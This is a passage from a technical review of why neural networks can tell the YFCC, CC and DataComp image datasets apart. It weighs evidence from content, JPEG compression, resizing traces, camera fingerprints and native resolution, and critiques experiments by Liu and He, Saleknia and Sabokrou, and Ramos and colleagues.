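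Saleknia and Sabokrou found similar themes, although they doubt that content explains most of the accuracy. They sorted images into three groups by their visual features, without using the dataset names, and matched each group to a dataset. Only 46.95% of the images fell into the group matched to their own dataset. Of those images, the ones from CC showed mainly people, clothes and interiors, the ones from DataComp showed single objects in the style of commercial photography, and the ones from YFCC showed landscapes, streets and vehicles.

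They then used CLIP to compare each of these images with nine short descriptions, three per theme. CLIP assigned 86.0% of the CC images, 84.1% of the DataComp images and 85.8% of the YFCC images to the expected theme. These percentages are weak evidence about the datasets as a whole because they exclude the majority of images, which had been placed in the wrong group, and because Saleknia and Sabokrou wrote the descriptions after looking at examples of correctly grouped images.

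*ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also uses a sparse autoencoder to find recurring visual patterns, but it mentions YFCC, CC and DataComp only as background. Its method needs images with category labels, which these three datasets lack. Its findings concern labelled collections such as ImageNet, where about 75% of the pictures of leatherback turtles show the animal on a beach and 15% show it underwater.

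### Naming a dataset from its objects

If the datasets differ in their objects, a list of the objects in an image should help to identify its source. Zeng and colleagues reduced each image to a list of the kinds of object that a recognition model found in it, and trained a logistic regression on these lists. The regression gives each kind of object a weight for each dataset and adds up the weights of those present. It identified the right dataset for about 52% of images.

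An even simpler rule did almost as well, classifying 50.4% of images correctly. A recognition model gave each image one of the thousand ImageNet labels, and the rule assigned the image to the dataset that had the most images with that label.

The list of objects leaves out their number, size and position. The network that received the object boxes had this information and scored 61.9%, although it was also a more flexible kind of classifier. These details seem to provide clues that the list alone does not. For example, a mug in the middle of an empty frame suggests a product page rather than a snapshot.

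Zeng and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the network trained on ordinary images also relies on objects. The first comes from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most influence a network's answer. It highlighted elephants in one picture, a table and chair in another, and a pen in a third. But Grad-CAM shows only where the useful information was. Objects also have more texture and sharper edges than an empty background, so processing marks may be easiest to detect there.

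The second is that the network was more accurate on kinds of object that came mostly from one dataset. This would happen if it used objects as clues, but it could also happen if it ignored them. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that networks recognise YFCC images most accurately, so accuracy would be high on objects that appear mostly in YFCC either way.

### Why the content differs

Zeng and colleagues trace the differences to where the images came from and how each dataset's makers filtered them. YFCC comes entirely from Flickr, where people tend to post personal photos and pictures of landscapes and social occasions. Its makers also left out pictures that users had marked as screenshots, which would have removed some graphics.

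CC and DataComp come from web pages of all kinds, which contain many advertisements, product photos and diagrams. Changpinyo and colleagues counted more than 100,000 web domains among CC's sources. They also replaced people's names with a placeholder in about a quarter of its captions, which is consistent with the dataset containing many pictures of people.

DataComp's filtering kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, where one object often dominates the picture. Zeng and colleagues think this may be why DataComp images contain so few objects. They also suspect that its CLIP filter favoured pictures with writing in them, since an image that contains words can match its caption especially well. On this view, a filter passes on the biases of the dataset or model it relies on, so they recommend using less biased ones.

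These explanations fit the evidence, but Zeng and colleagues did not test them. One test would be to compare DataComp with the much larger pool its makers selected it from. If images in the pool had more objects and less writing than those in DataComp, the filters would be the likely cause of the difference from YFCC. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be the web pages themselves.

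## What low-level signatures do images carry, and do networks encode them?

The captions showed that the YCD datasets differ in content, but their image files were also produced and processed differently. Cameras, compression and resizing all leave traces in the pixels, which forensic analysts use to work out where a photograph came from and whether someone has altered it. *Statistical Tools for Digital Image Forensics* (Popescu, 2004) describes detectors for resizing, repeated JPEG compression and inconsistent noise, among others, none of which needs a watermark.

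### JPEG compression

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. The encoder, the program that writes the file, first separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at half the resolution, which is called chroma subsampling. In its most common form, the four pixels of a 2-by-2 square keep their own brightness but share one pair of colour values, so six numbers replace twelve. This slightly blurs sharp boundaries between colours.

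The encoder then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone to fine ripples. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number that gives its strength. In the notation of Farid (2006), in *Digital Image Ballistics from JPEG Quantization*, the encoder rounds each coefficient c as follows:

ĉ = round(c/q).

Here q is the step size and ĉ is the whole number stored in the file. To display the image, a program multiplies ĉ by q. A coefficient of 37 is stored as 4 and restored as 40 with a step of 10, but is stored as 2 and restored as 32 with a step of 16. A weak coefficient of 7 becomes 10 with the smaller step and 0 with the larger one, so heavy compression removes faint detail.

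A complete table of steps has 192 entries, 64 for the brightness channel and 64 for each of the two colour channels. Manufacturers choose their own tables. Farid's example, a Nikon Coolpix 2500, used steps from 1 to 12 for brightness and from 2 to 10 for colour, with larger steps for finer patterns. He compared the tables of 204 digital cameras, using one image from each at its highest quality setting. Sixty-two cameras had a table that no other camera shared. The rest shared tables in groups of 2 to 28 cameras, usually from the same manufacturer, although one group of 23 included models from Kodak, Nikon, Olympus, Pentax and Sony. Photoshop's tables matched none of the cameras' tables. A collection of files straight from cameras could therefore differ from a collection of edited images even if both showed the same things.

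A network receives only the decoded pixels, without the table, but the pixels still contain evidence of the steps. A step of 10, for example, produces coefficients such as 40, −20 and 30, which are all multiples of 10. Li, Ng and colleagues (2014), in *JPEG Noises beyond the First Compression Cycle*, use this regularity to estimate the steps when no record of them remains. They try many possible steps and measure how far the coefficients lie from the nearest multiple of each. The distances for the true step are small but not zero, because decoding rounds the pixels to whole numbers. The distances are also small for any number that divides the true step, such as 5 in this example, so the estimate is the largest step that fits well.

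This method relies on the original grid of blocks, which resizing disturbs. Shrinking an image from 500 pixels to 256 leaves each 8-pixel block about 4 pixels wide. Dataset classifiers usually receive resized images, so they may not be able to recover the exact steps. They could still roughly estimate the compression from missing detail and faint block edges.

### Resizing

A network that detects very fine patterns can tell an enlarged image from a reduced one, even when both are now the same size. A wave pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, one light and one dark, so an image 100 pixels wide can hold at most 50 cycles across, and one 224 pixels wide can hold 112. Enlarging the smaller image to 224 pixels adds no real detail, so it has almost nothing between 50 and 112 cycles. An image reduced from 640 pixels to 224 can fill the whole range, because the original had room for 320 cycles.

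*WaiT for the Signal* (2026), a paper on image generation, discards every source image whose shorter side is below the target size. Such images would have to be enlarged, and they would then lack the fine detail the generator is supposed to learn.

Enlargement also makes some pixels predictable from their neighbours. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values of 10, 20 and 40. A program that roughly doubles the width by linear interpolation inserts the average between each pair, which gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40. Every second pixel is exactly the average of its neighbours. Pixels in an ordinary photograph are often close to the average of their neighbours, but seldom exactly equal to it at regular intervals.

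The interval depends on how much the program enlarged the image. When 100 pixels become 224, every 25 old pixels turn into 56 new ones, so the pattern of dependence repeats every 56 pixels instead of every two. Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, showed how to detect such correlations automatically in any part of an image. They wanted to expose forgeries, since someone who pastes a person into a photograph often has to resize or rotate the cut-out first. They demonstrated the method on uncompressed images and on JPEG and GIF files with very little compression. Rounding in a heavily compressed web image could hide much of this pattern.

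Shrinking an image leaves traces that depend on the method. The crudest method keeps only every second or third pixel. Keeping every second pixel turns alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, into a solid black or solid white area. With less regular patterns, it produces false, coarser patterns, an effect known as aliasing. To avoid this, a program should blur the image just enough to remove detail that the smaller version cannot hold. It does this by making each new pixel a weighted average of several old ones. The common filters (box, bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos) use different weights.

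Some software does not blur images enough when shrinking them. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, compared several widely used programming libraries and found that the same filter gave visibly different results in different libraries. The image library PIL averages over a wider area the more it shrinks an image, but OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch used a fixed area by default, which caused aliasing. When Parmar and colleagues reduced portraits from 1,024 pixels to 299, hair and glasses looked noisier with TensorFlow and PyTorch than with PIL, and an object recognition network produced different features. JPEG compression also changed the features. If the training images were JPEGs, an image generator could even get a better realism score when its pictures were saved as JPEGs too.

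Shrinking an image also reduces its noise. Going from 640 to 224 pixels per side combines roughly eight old pixels into each new one, which would cut independent random noise to about a third. After resizing, large originals can therefore look cleaner as well as sharper than small ones.

This matters for YCD because its three datasets differ in native resolution, as Saleknia and Sabokrou found. Liu and He added another difference when they shrank large images before storing them and again for the network. Smaller images skipped the first step.

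### Traces of the camera

Every camera sensor has millions of light-sensitive cells, some of which consistently report slightly too much light and others too little (Farid, 2015, *Photo Forensics*). This pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity, appears in nearly every picture from that camera. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006), in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, showed how to use it to identify the individual camera.

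Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, gives the usual model:

I = I₀(1 + K) + θ.

I is the recorded image, I₀ is the image a perfect sensor would record, K is the fingerprint and θ is other noise. All four have a value for each pixel. If K is 0.01 at a pixel, the sensor records 1% too much light there, which turns a brightness of 200 into 202 and a brightness of 50 into 50.5.

To estimate the fingerprint, an analyst takes several pictures from the same camera and runs each through a program that removes noise. Subtracting the cleaned picture from the original leaves a residual, W, which contains the fingerprint along with random noise and some remnants of the scene. The estimate for each pixel is

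K̂ = Σ WI / Σ I²,

where the sums run over the pictures. Random noise tends to cancel out, while the fingerprint stays the same. A handful of pictures of an evenly lit surface is usually enough. The analyst then checks whether the residual of a new picture correlates with the estimated fingerprint.

In an earlier version of the work, Lukáš and colleagues matched several thousand images to the right camera out of nine without error, although two of the cameras were the same model. The method also worked after JPEG compression or resizing. Kirchner describes a much larger test, with over a million images from several thousand cameras, that matched 97.62% of images to their camera with a false alarm rate of 2.4 in 100,000.

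This fingerprint is probably not a major cue in dataset classification. The web collections contain pictures from many cameras, so recognising any one camera would help with few images. Matching a fingerprint also requires each pixel to line up with the same sensor cell. Analysts can search for the right alignment after cropping or resizing, but a network that receives randomly cropped images would have to learn the fingerprint in every position. Even without cropping, a modern phone may correct lens distortion or merge several exposures, and both shift parts of the picture.

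Traces that many cameras share are more promising. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which creates correlations like those from enlarging an image. Kirchner recommends removing such common patterns from a fingerprint estimate because they can make two different cameras look like the same one. But these patterns would help a network recognise a type of camera. Lenses, noise levels and built-in sharpening could also help.

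### Linear probes for processing settings

Forensic programs can detect these traces, but ordinary vision networks may not encode them. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 visual encoders, none of which had been trained to identify cameras or processing settings. Twenty-four were image-text models, such as CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which are trained to match pictures with their captions. Eleven were supervised models trained to classify ImageNet pictures by object. The other 12 were self-supervised models from the DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3 families.

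Ramos and colleagues froze each encoder and trained linear probes on its features to predict 12 attributes, four about processing and eight about the camera.

| Attribute | Number of classes | Chance level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 16.7 |
| Sharpening | 3 | 33.3 |
| Resizing | 3 | 33.3 |
| Interpolation method | 4 | 25.0 |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1 |
| Camera model | 88 | 1.1 |
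| Smartphone model | 12 | 8.3 |
| Smartphone or other camera | 2 | 50.0 |
| Exposure time | 16 | 6.3 |
| Aperture | 17 | 5.9 |
| Sensor sensitivity (ISO) | 16 | 6.3 |
| Focal length | 13 | 7.7 |

The processing was mild, and people would often not notice it. For compression, Ramos and colleagues combined three JPEG quality settings (75, 85 and 95) with two kinds of chroma subsampling. For resizing, they kept the image at its original size, halved its width and height, or doubled both. For interpolation, they changed the size by a random amount of up to 20% using one of four filters.

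Sharpening exaggerates the difference between an image and a blurred copy of itself:

sharp(I) = αI + (1 − α) blur(I).

They set α to 1, 2 and 4, where 1 leaves the image unchanged. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the blurred copy has 90 at that point, sharpening gives 110 with α = 2 and 130 with α = 4.

They gave each training image a random setting, then tested the probe on held-out images with every setting in turn. Because the settings were unrelated to the images' subjects, the probe could not use the subject to predict the processing. The images came from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures, and already carried traces of earlier processing, so the probe had to detect the new traces on top of the old ones.

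Image-text models did best overall. Some exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet for compression, sharpening and resizing, and an image-text ConvNeXt was the most accurate encoder for all four attributes. Many supervised models also did well, especially other ConvNeXts. Self-supervised models generally did worst. The interpolation method was the hardest attribute for every type of encoder, but the best image-text and supervised models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

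The resizing result matters for dataset classification because it shows that a uniform input size doesn't hide an image's earlier size from a network. The encoders take images of a fixed size, so the probe could detect earlier resizing only from its effect on the pixels. The result doesn't show how much a classifier trained on YCD relies on that information, since YCD images also differ in content.

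### Camera settings with most of the picture hidden

Researchers can't randomly assign cameras to existing photographs, so the camera tests needed different controls. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photos that still had their camera metadata. They included at most ten photos per user per month, used the same number of test images for each class, and put no photographer in both the training and test sets. Otherwise a probe might have recognised a photographer's favourite subject or style instead of the camera.

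A network could still use subject matter to guess how a photo was taken. People often photograph birds with long lenses, for example, so a network that recognises a bird could guess the focal length without detecting any trace of the lens. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each image, leaving only a thin frame visible, and the encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet objects successfully. An earlier version of the study gives the figure as 90%. In the revised version, all encoders use the same resizing and cropping, the mask is applied after the crop, and the 95% mask is equivalent to the original 90% mask.

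Even with this mask, the encoders' features predicted camera attributes well above chance. Every image-text model identified the camera's manufacturer with over 20% accuracy, where chance is 11.1%, and some passed 30%. Some supervised models stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised model passed 30%. The types of encoder differed less than they did for processing, and self-supervised models were the best on some attributes.

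The mask does not remove all content. A frame of bright sky or dark wall could still help to predict exposure time, even if nobody could tell what the photograph showed. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that a photograph's subject helps to predict how someone took it.

Ramos and colleagues also tested ImageNet-ES, a set of ImageNet pictures photographed again under different camera settings. Without masking, all types of encoder identified the exposure time, aperture and ISO setting with accuracy well above the 25% expected by chance. The settings varied much more than in the Flickr photos, with ISO values up to 12,800 compared with 3,200, so some of the differences may have been easy to see.

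### Similar features for similar cameras

A probe can find information that has little effect on how an encoder is normally used. In image search, for instance, a program compares the features of a query image with those of other images and returns the most similar ones. Ramos and colleagues tested whether the camera affects these comparisons. For each Flickr photo, they found the photos with the most similar features and counted how many came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other).

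| Encoder | Type | Same camera type among nearest 10 (%) | Among nearest 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Image-text | 70.0 | 67.6 |
| SigLIP | Image-text | 59.0 | 56.4 |
| MoCo v3 | Self-supervised | 58.3 | 54.8 |
| ConvNeXt | Supervised | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| ViT | Supervised | 53.1 | 52.4 |

This test did not mask the images, so part of the effect may come from people using phones and other cameras for different subjects. SigLIP was barely ahead of MoCo v3. CLIP's lead was much larger, but the table covers only six of the 47 encoders.

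To rule out differences in subject, Ramos and colleagues made a dataset, PairCams, of 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, with one photograph taken on a smartphone and the other on an older digital camera. They used no flash and left the exposure and white balance on automatic.

The task was to take one photograph as the query and find its partner among other images. Every encoder did worse when the incorrect candidates came from the same type of camera as the query, which would not happen if the encoders represented only what the pictures showed. This change alone could reduce recall@1, the share of queries for which the partner is the most similar image, from nearly 1 to below 0.85. Image-text models had the largest drops.

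This is the clearest evidence that camera traces affect the encoders' comparisons, because the wrong answers showed other objects or scenes in both versions of the test. It doesn't identify which trace is responsible. The phones were mostly released in 2018 or later and the other cameras in 2014 or earlier, so they differed in sensors, lenses and built-in software.

### Object recognition when processing matches or conflicts

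Ramos and colleagues ran a similar test with processing settings and object recognition. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the labelled images whose features are closest to a test image's and assigns their most common label. It used the ten nearest images for ImageNet and the nearest one for iNaturalist.

They compared five arrangements. In this table, A is the processing setting of the test image and B is a different setting.

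| Arrangement | Labelled images of the same class | Labelled images of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | A | A |
| All different | B | B |
| Same class matches | A | B |
| Other classes match | B | A |
| Random | Any setting | Any setting |

Suppose the test image shows a dog at JPEG quality 75. When the same class matches, the labelled dogs also have quality 75 and everything else has quality 95. An encoder sensitive to compression will then place the test image closer to the labelled dogs, which helps it get the right answer. When the other classes match, the cats and chairs have quality 75 and the labelled dogs do not, so the same sensitivity makes the encoder more likely to be wrong.

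The last two of these effects were large for some encoders and settings. JPEG compression had the most influence, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method mostly made no significant difference. Image-text models were the most sensitive, then some supervised models, mainly ConvNeXts. Self-supervised models were the least sensitive.

When all the labelled images had a different setting from the test image, or their settings were random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the settings matched. Standard robustness tests resemble the first case, so they can make an encoder seem almost unaffected by mild compression. The larger effect appears only when the processing is related to the class.

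The arrangements that link processing to class are artificial because each test image needs its own set of labelled images. Ramos and colleagues regard them as extreme cases that could still arise for a particular image in practice. A weaker link would presumably have a smaller effect.

### The role of data augmentation

Ramos and colleagues suspect that data augmentation is the main reason for the differences between types of encoder. Self-supervised training usually changes an image's colours, blurs it or converts it to greyscale, and rewards the encoder for producing similar features for the altered versions. This discourages features that depend heavily on sharpness or exact colours. Image-text models usually train with much lighter changes, which don't discourage such features.

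To test this, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on 15 million YFCC images, with and without random blurring, greyscale conversion and colour changes. They did this once from scratch and once from a model already trained on LAION. In both cases, the augmentation greatly reduced the accuracy of probes for processing settings and made object recognition much less sensitive to processing. Probes for camera attributes also tended to become less accurate, but the drop was smaller and less consistent. Blurring and colour changes may do less to hide differences between lenses and sensors.

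The experiment supports their explanation because it changes the augmentation while keeping the type of model and the training images the same. But augmentation cannot be the only factor, because SigLIP encodes less information about some attributes, such as JPEG compression, than other image-text models, although it doesn't use heavy augmentation either. Differences in training data may also matter. According to *Invisible Shortcuts*, the sensitivity arises because how an image was processed is correlated with what it shows in the training data.

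## How much of the accuracy comes from content and how much from resolution?

Liu and He concluded in 2024 that low-level signatures are not the main reason networks can tell YFCC, CC and DataComp apart. In April 2026, Saleknia and Sabokrou argued that the networks mainly recognise traces of native resolution, and that the datasets differ much less in content than the high accuracy suggests. In their experiments, the two teams used very different amounts of training data and prepared the images differently.

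### Damaging the images

Liu and He considered two low-level signatures, differences in JPEG compression and differences in how finely the files record colour. They reasoned that damaging the images should disrupt such faint signatures. For each type of damage, they altered every training and test image in the same way and trained a new network.

| Damage | Accuracy on YCD (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7 |
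| Random colour changes, weaker | 81.1 |
| Random colour changes, stronger | 80.2 |
| Blur, radius 3 | 80.9 |
| Blur, radius 5 | 78.1 |
| Random noise, weaker | 77.3 |
| Random noise, stronger | 75.1 |
| Shrinking to 64 by 64 pixels | 78.4 |
| Shrinking to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4 |

Accuracy stayed at more than twice the chance level of 33.3% under every type of damage. Liu and He infer from this that the networks use more than low-level signatures. The inference holds for any signature that the damage removes, but they did not measure how much of each signature survived. They also never combined the types of damage, so a network that had lost one signature could have used another.

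### Differences in native resolution

Saleknia and Sabokrou noticed that raw image sizes differed between datasets. They averaged each image's height and width and plotted how common each size was. YFCC images fell within a narrow range, while DataComp's sizes varied widely. Most images around 100 pixels came from DataComp, and CC was the most common source around 640 pixels. CC has no very small images because Changpinyo and colleagues accepted only images larger than 400 pixels.

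In their view, Liu and He tested only the signatures that are easy to disrupt. Changing the colours or adding noise may hide compression marks, but an enlarged thumbnail still lacks the fine detail of a shrunken photograph. The objection is weaker for blurring and shrinking, which remove fine detail from all the images. Accuracy was still about 78% with the stronger blur and when the images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

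To illustrate how much image size reveals, Saleknia and Sabokrou printed nine pictures from YFCC and CC at their true relative sizes, next to a plot of image sizes in the two datasets. They call telling these pictures apart "almost trivial", but they did not test this on volunteers, and the example leaves out DataComp.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then examined the mistakes of the three networks they had trained on YCD. Most of the misclassified images had sizes that are common in more than one dataset, as expected if the networks relied on resolution. But size and content may be related, so images of ambiguous size may also have ambiguous content. A tiny web image, for example, is more likely to be an icon or a product thumbnail. Saleknia and Sabokrou accept that the pattern does not prove that resolution is the only cause.

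They also point out that the networks did best on YFCC, which has the narrowest range of image sizes, and often confused DataComp with LAION, whose images are similar in size. But DataComp and LAION also share a web archive and a CLIP filter, so their content is probably similar too. YFCC must also differ in some way other than resolution, because it was the easiest dataset to recognise in Zeng and colleagues' mean-colour test, where the images had no detail from which a network could infer native resolution.

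### Textures that show nothing

To separate resolution from content, Saleknia and Sabokrou made computer-generated textures with no recognisable objects or scenes. They made 1,000 at 100 by 100 pixels and 1,000 at 640 by 640, and gave them to the networks they had already trained on YCD.

| Network | Size of texture (pixels) | Called YFCC | Called CC | Called DataComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 100 | 80 | 112 | 808 |
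| MViTv2 | 100 | 153 | 101 | 746 |
| EfficientViT | 100 | 102 | 67 | 831 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 640 | 264 | 510 | 226 |
| MViTv2 | 640 | 247 | 493 | 260 |
| EfficientViT | 640 | 196 | 571 | 233 |

All three networks classified most of the small textures as DataComp and about half of the large ones as CC, the datasets in which images of those respective sizes are most common. This is the best evidence in the paper that the networks respond to native resolution, because a classifier that used only objects and scenes should not have treated the two sizes so differently.

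This test cannot measure how much resolution matters for ordinary pictures. A texture contains no objects or scenes, so the network has to rely on other cues, even if it would give them little weight in an ordinary photograph. Enlarging a small texture may also make it look coarser and more like a simple graphic, and DataComp has many graphics. The networks still classified 67 to 112 of the small textures as CC, although CC's rules exclude images of that size.

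Real pictures would make a better test. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) used them in a related task, the detection of AI-generated images. Its detectors had learned from a collection in which real and generated images differed in compression. When the researchers compressed generated images, the detectors classified more of them as real. But compression might have destroyed the marks of the generator, so the researchers also compressed real photographs that had never been compressed before. The detectors then classified these as real more accurately, reaching 94.8% even at the mild JPEG quality setting of 95. Since real photographs have no generator marks to destroy, the detectors must have been responding to the compression itself.

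For YCD, an experimenter could take large CC photographs, shrink them to various sizes, and count how often a trained network's prediction changed to DataComp. Mild shrinking would barely alter the visible content, so frequent changes in prediction after it would indicate that the network relied heavily on resolution.

### Resizing twice, and the residue of resizing

Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained new networks on two altered versions of the images. In the first, they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, to reduce the differences that a single resizing leaves. The second consisted of residuals, the differences between each original and a copy resized to 224 by 224 pixels and back.

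| Network | Ordinary images (%) | Two-step resizing (%) | Residuals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.2 | 70.9 | 88.5 |
| EfficientViT | 85.0 | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| MViTv2 | 86.5 | 68.4 | 89.4 |

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude from the first column of altered images that the networks had relied partly on traces of resizing. They conclude from the second column that such traces are enough to identify the datasets.

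Neither version isolates the traces, because a residual also contains some content. It holds everything in the original that is too fine for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, including object edges, cloth texture and small print. Zeng and colleagues got 71.0% accuracy from drawings of edges alone.

Native resolution is also easier to detect from residuals than from ordinary images. If an image is only 100 pixels wide, the first step enlarges it and the second shrinks it back to almost the same picture, so the residual is nearly blank. An image 640 pixels wide loses a lot of detail in the first step, which leaves a strong residual. A network could therefore recognise many small DataComp images from their nearly blank residuals alone. The 88–89% accuracy is good evidence that a network can identify the datasets from fine detail and native resolution together, but a network given ordinary images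 may use other cues.

Two-step resizing removes content along with the traces. A 112 by 112 picture has a quarter as many pixels as a 224 by 224 one, and enlarging it does not restore the lost detail. Small objects, lettering and fabric become harder to recognise, which could account for part of the 13 to 18 percentage point drop in accuracy.

### Why did accuracy stay higher at 64 by 64 pixels?

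Liu and He's network scored 78.4% on images of 64 by 64 pixels, which had about a third as many pixels as the 112-pixel versions. Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks scored 68% to 72% after two-step resizing. Shrinking an image further cannot add information about its source, so the 112-pixel versions should support an accuracy of at least about 78%, apart from small effects of cropping and the resizing method. Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks evidently failed to learn some of the information about source that the images contained.

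A likely reason is that Saleknia and Sabokrou trained on 10,000 images per dataset instead of a million. With so few, Liu and He's network reached only 72.4% on undamaged images. Earlier training on ImageNet made up for the smaller sample on ordinary images, but it used sharper pictures and may have helped less with blurred ones. If so, two-step resizing would look more damaging than it is. Repeating the experiment with a million images per dataset would settle this.

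Shrinking images to 64 by 64 pixels should also remove most of the differences due to native resolution. An image that size can hold at most 32 cycles of light and dark across its width. Originals 100 and 640 pixels wide both have enough detail to fill that range, so the smaller one no longer looks blurred by comparison.

Some traces of native resolution could survive shrinking to 64 pixels. A JPEG block from a 100-pixel original would still be several pixels wide, while one from a 640-pixel original would be less than one pixel wide, so heavy compression might still reveal some of the small originals. Differences in noise could also survive. The 78.4% accuracy therefore doesn't reflect content alone, although native resolution can't easily explain most of it.

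Liu and He limited each image's shorter side to 500 pixels. This removed the size differences among large images with little effect on accuracy, so their network did not need them. The limit did not remove the difference between a 100-pixel and a 500-pixel image.

Saleknia and Sabokrou describe no such limit and resized their images directly to 224 by 224 pixels. This squashes any picture that is not square, so their networks may have learned from the shape of the original as well as its size. Liu and He kept the proportions and cropped a square. Both studies reached about 85% accuracy on ordinary images, but their networks could have used somewhat different cues.

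### Why do more training images help?

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that more training images help by giving the network a better estimate of each dataset's typical resolutions. To support this, they plotted the sizes of 20, 200 and 2,000 images from CC next to those of the full dataset. Larger samples matched the full dataset more closely, and the match was nearly perfect with 2,000 images.

This plot fits poorly with their explanation. If 2,000 images are enough to learn CC's image sizes, a network should gain little from more than 10,000. But in Liu and He's experiments, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points between 10,000 and a million images per dataset. A network has to detect traces of the sizes in pixels, and learning to do that may take far more images than estimating the distribution of sizes. But the same explanation would work for any regularity that is hard to detect, including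 one in content.

Data augmentation provides further, though modest, evidence against the resolution account. The random cropping in these experiments takes pieces of varying size and rescales each to 224 by 224 pixels. The network therefore receives the same photograph enlarged by different amounts, which makes blur a less reliable guide to native resolution. Yet random cropping raised accuracy with a million images per dataset from 76.8% to 84.2%. Cropping also makes memorising harder, however, and this could have outweighed any loss of information about resolution.

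### Clustering images without dataset labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou think the whole approach of training on dataset labels is flawed. Training rewards a network for using any cue that separates the datasets, so if an experimenter removes compression marks, the network can use resolution instead, and after that image proportions or something else. They call this the "Whac-a-Mole Dilemma". They instead group the images by their features, without using the dataset labels, and check whether the groups match the datasets.

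They obtained the features from DINOv2, because self-supervised encoders had been the least sensitive to processing in the tests by Ramos and colleagues. They then used UMAP to reduce each image's features to 20 numbers while trying to keep similar images close together. Finally, they divided the images into three groups with k-means clustering, which places three centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearest one, then moves the centres and reassigns the images until the groups stop changing.

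Saleknia and Sabokrou computed accuracy by matching each group with a different dataset, choosing the matching that gave the most correct answers. They also trained two classifiers on dataset labels using the same encoder. One was a linear probe, and the other also fine-tuned the encoder's last stage.

| Method | YCD (%) | YCD with WIT and LAION (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Clustering | 46.95 | 31.47 |
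| Linear probe | 66.91 | 48.89 |
| Adjusting the encoder's last stage | 85.67 | 70.36 |

They conclude that most of the apparent difference between the datasets disappears without the labels. The 46.95% is close to the average human score on YCD, but they attach no special importance to this.

The figure stayed low with other encoders and clustering methods. Larger versions of DINOv2 gave 46.4% and 46.0%, and a different encoder gave 47.3%. Two other clustering methods gave 44.5% and 47.1%. Without UMAP, accuracy fell to 40.0%. The same procedure recovered known categories well, such as the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. It grouped 81.8% of those pictures correctly, and 96.4% with the largest version of DINOv2.

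Saleknia and Sabokrou also tested whether clustering ignores resolution. They made a new version of each DataComp picture with a super-resolution model, which enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail, and then tried to separate the originals from the new versions. Adjusting the encoder gave 95.4% accuracy. A linear probe gave 76.6%, so DINOv2's features contain traces of this processing, but clustering scored 50.0%, the same as guessing.

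This control shows convincingly that the clusters did not follow the processing difference, although it was present in the features. But the two sets had the same content, so a method that found no difference at all would also have scored 50%. Another control could use two collections with the same processing but different proportions of, say, street scenes and product photos, and measure how much of that difference clustering recovers.

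### What clustering can miss

Datasets with different content can still get a low clustering score. Suppose dataset A contains equal numbers of cars and roses, and dataset B equal numbers of buses and tulips. Anyone who can tell these four things apart can name the dataset every time. But if a clustering method has to form two groups, it will probably put the vehicles in one and the flowers in the other. Each group is then half A and half B, and clustering scores 50%, the chance level.

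Clustering follows the largest divisions in the features, which may not be the ones that separate the datasets. People, products and landscapes occur in all three YCD collections in different proportions, and each of these groups may contain smaller differences that three clusters cannot capture. The test on CIFAR-10 does not address this, because its labels are kinds of object, which DINOv2's features tend to separate.

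Under Saleknia and Sabokrou's own definition, the ideal content-only classifier would learn which kinds of content are more common in each dataset, so it would need the dataset labels. The clusters give one possible rule for naming the dataset, so if they reflect only content, their accuracy is a lower bound on what a content-only classifier could achieve.

The 66.1% accuracy from long captions confirms that the true figure is higher than 46.95%.

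### The check with up to ten clusters

Saleknia and Sabokrou anticipated the objection that three clusters might be too few, and repeated the clustering on YCD with 2 to 10 groups. With more groups than datasets, they could no longer match each group to a different dataset, so they measured the agreement by normalised mutual information (NMI):

NMI = 2I / (H(C) + H(Ĉ)).

Here C is the dataset an image came from and Ĉ is its cluster. H is the entropy, the uncertainty about the dataset or the cluster, measured in bits. I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the dataset. The reported NMI is on a scale from 0 to 100.

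In the example with cars and roses, NMI is 0 with two clusters. With four clusters, one for each subject, an image's cluster determines its dataset. I and H(C) are then both 1 bit and H(Ĉ) is 2 bits, so NMI rises to about 67. Saleknia and Sabokrou looked for such a rise in YCD and found none. NMI was 9.0 with two clusters and 6.6 with three, stayed between 6.3 and 6.5 up to nine clusters, and was 7.4 with ten. They take this as confirmation that the datasets overlap in content.

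But mutual information can increase while NMI stays constant, because H(Ĉ) in the denominator grows with the number of clusters. If the clusters are about equal in size, the figures imply that mutual information is about 0.10 bits with three clusters and 0.18 bits with ten. On this estimate, ten clusters contain almost three quarters more information about the dataset than three do, and the amount rises at every step in between.

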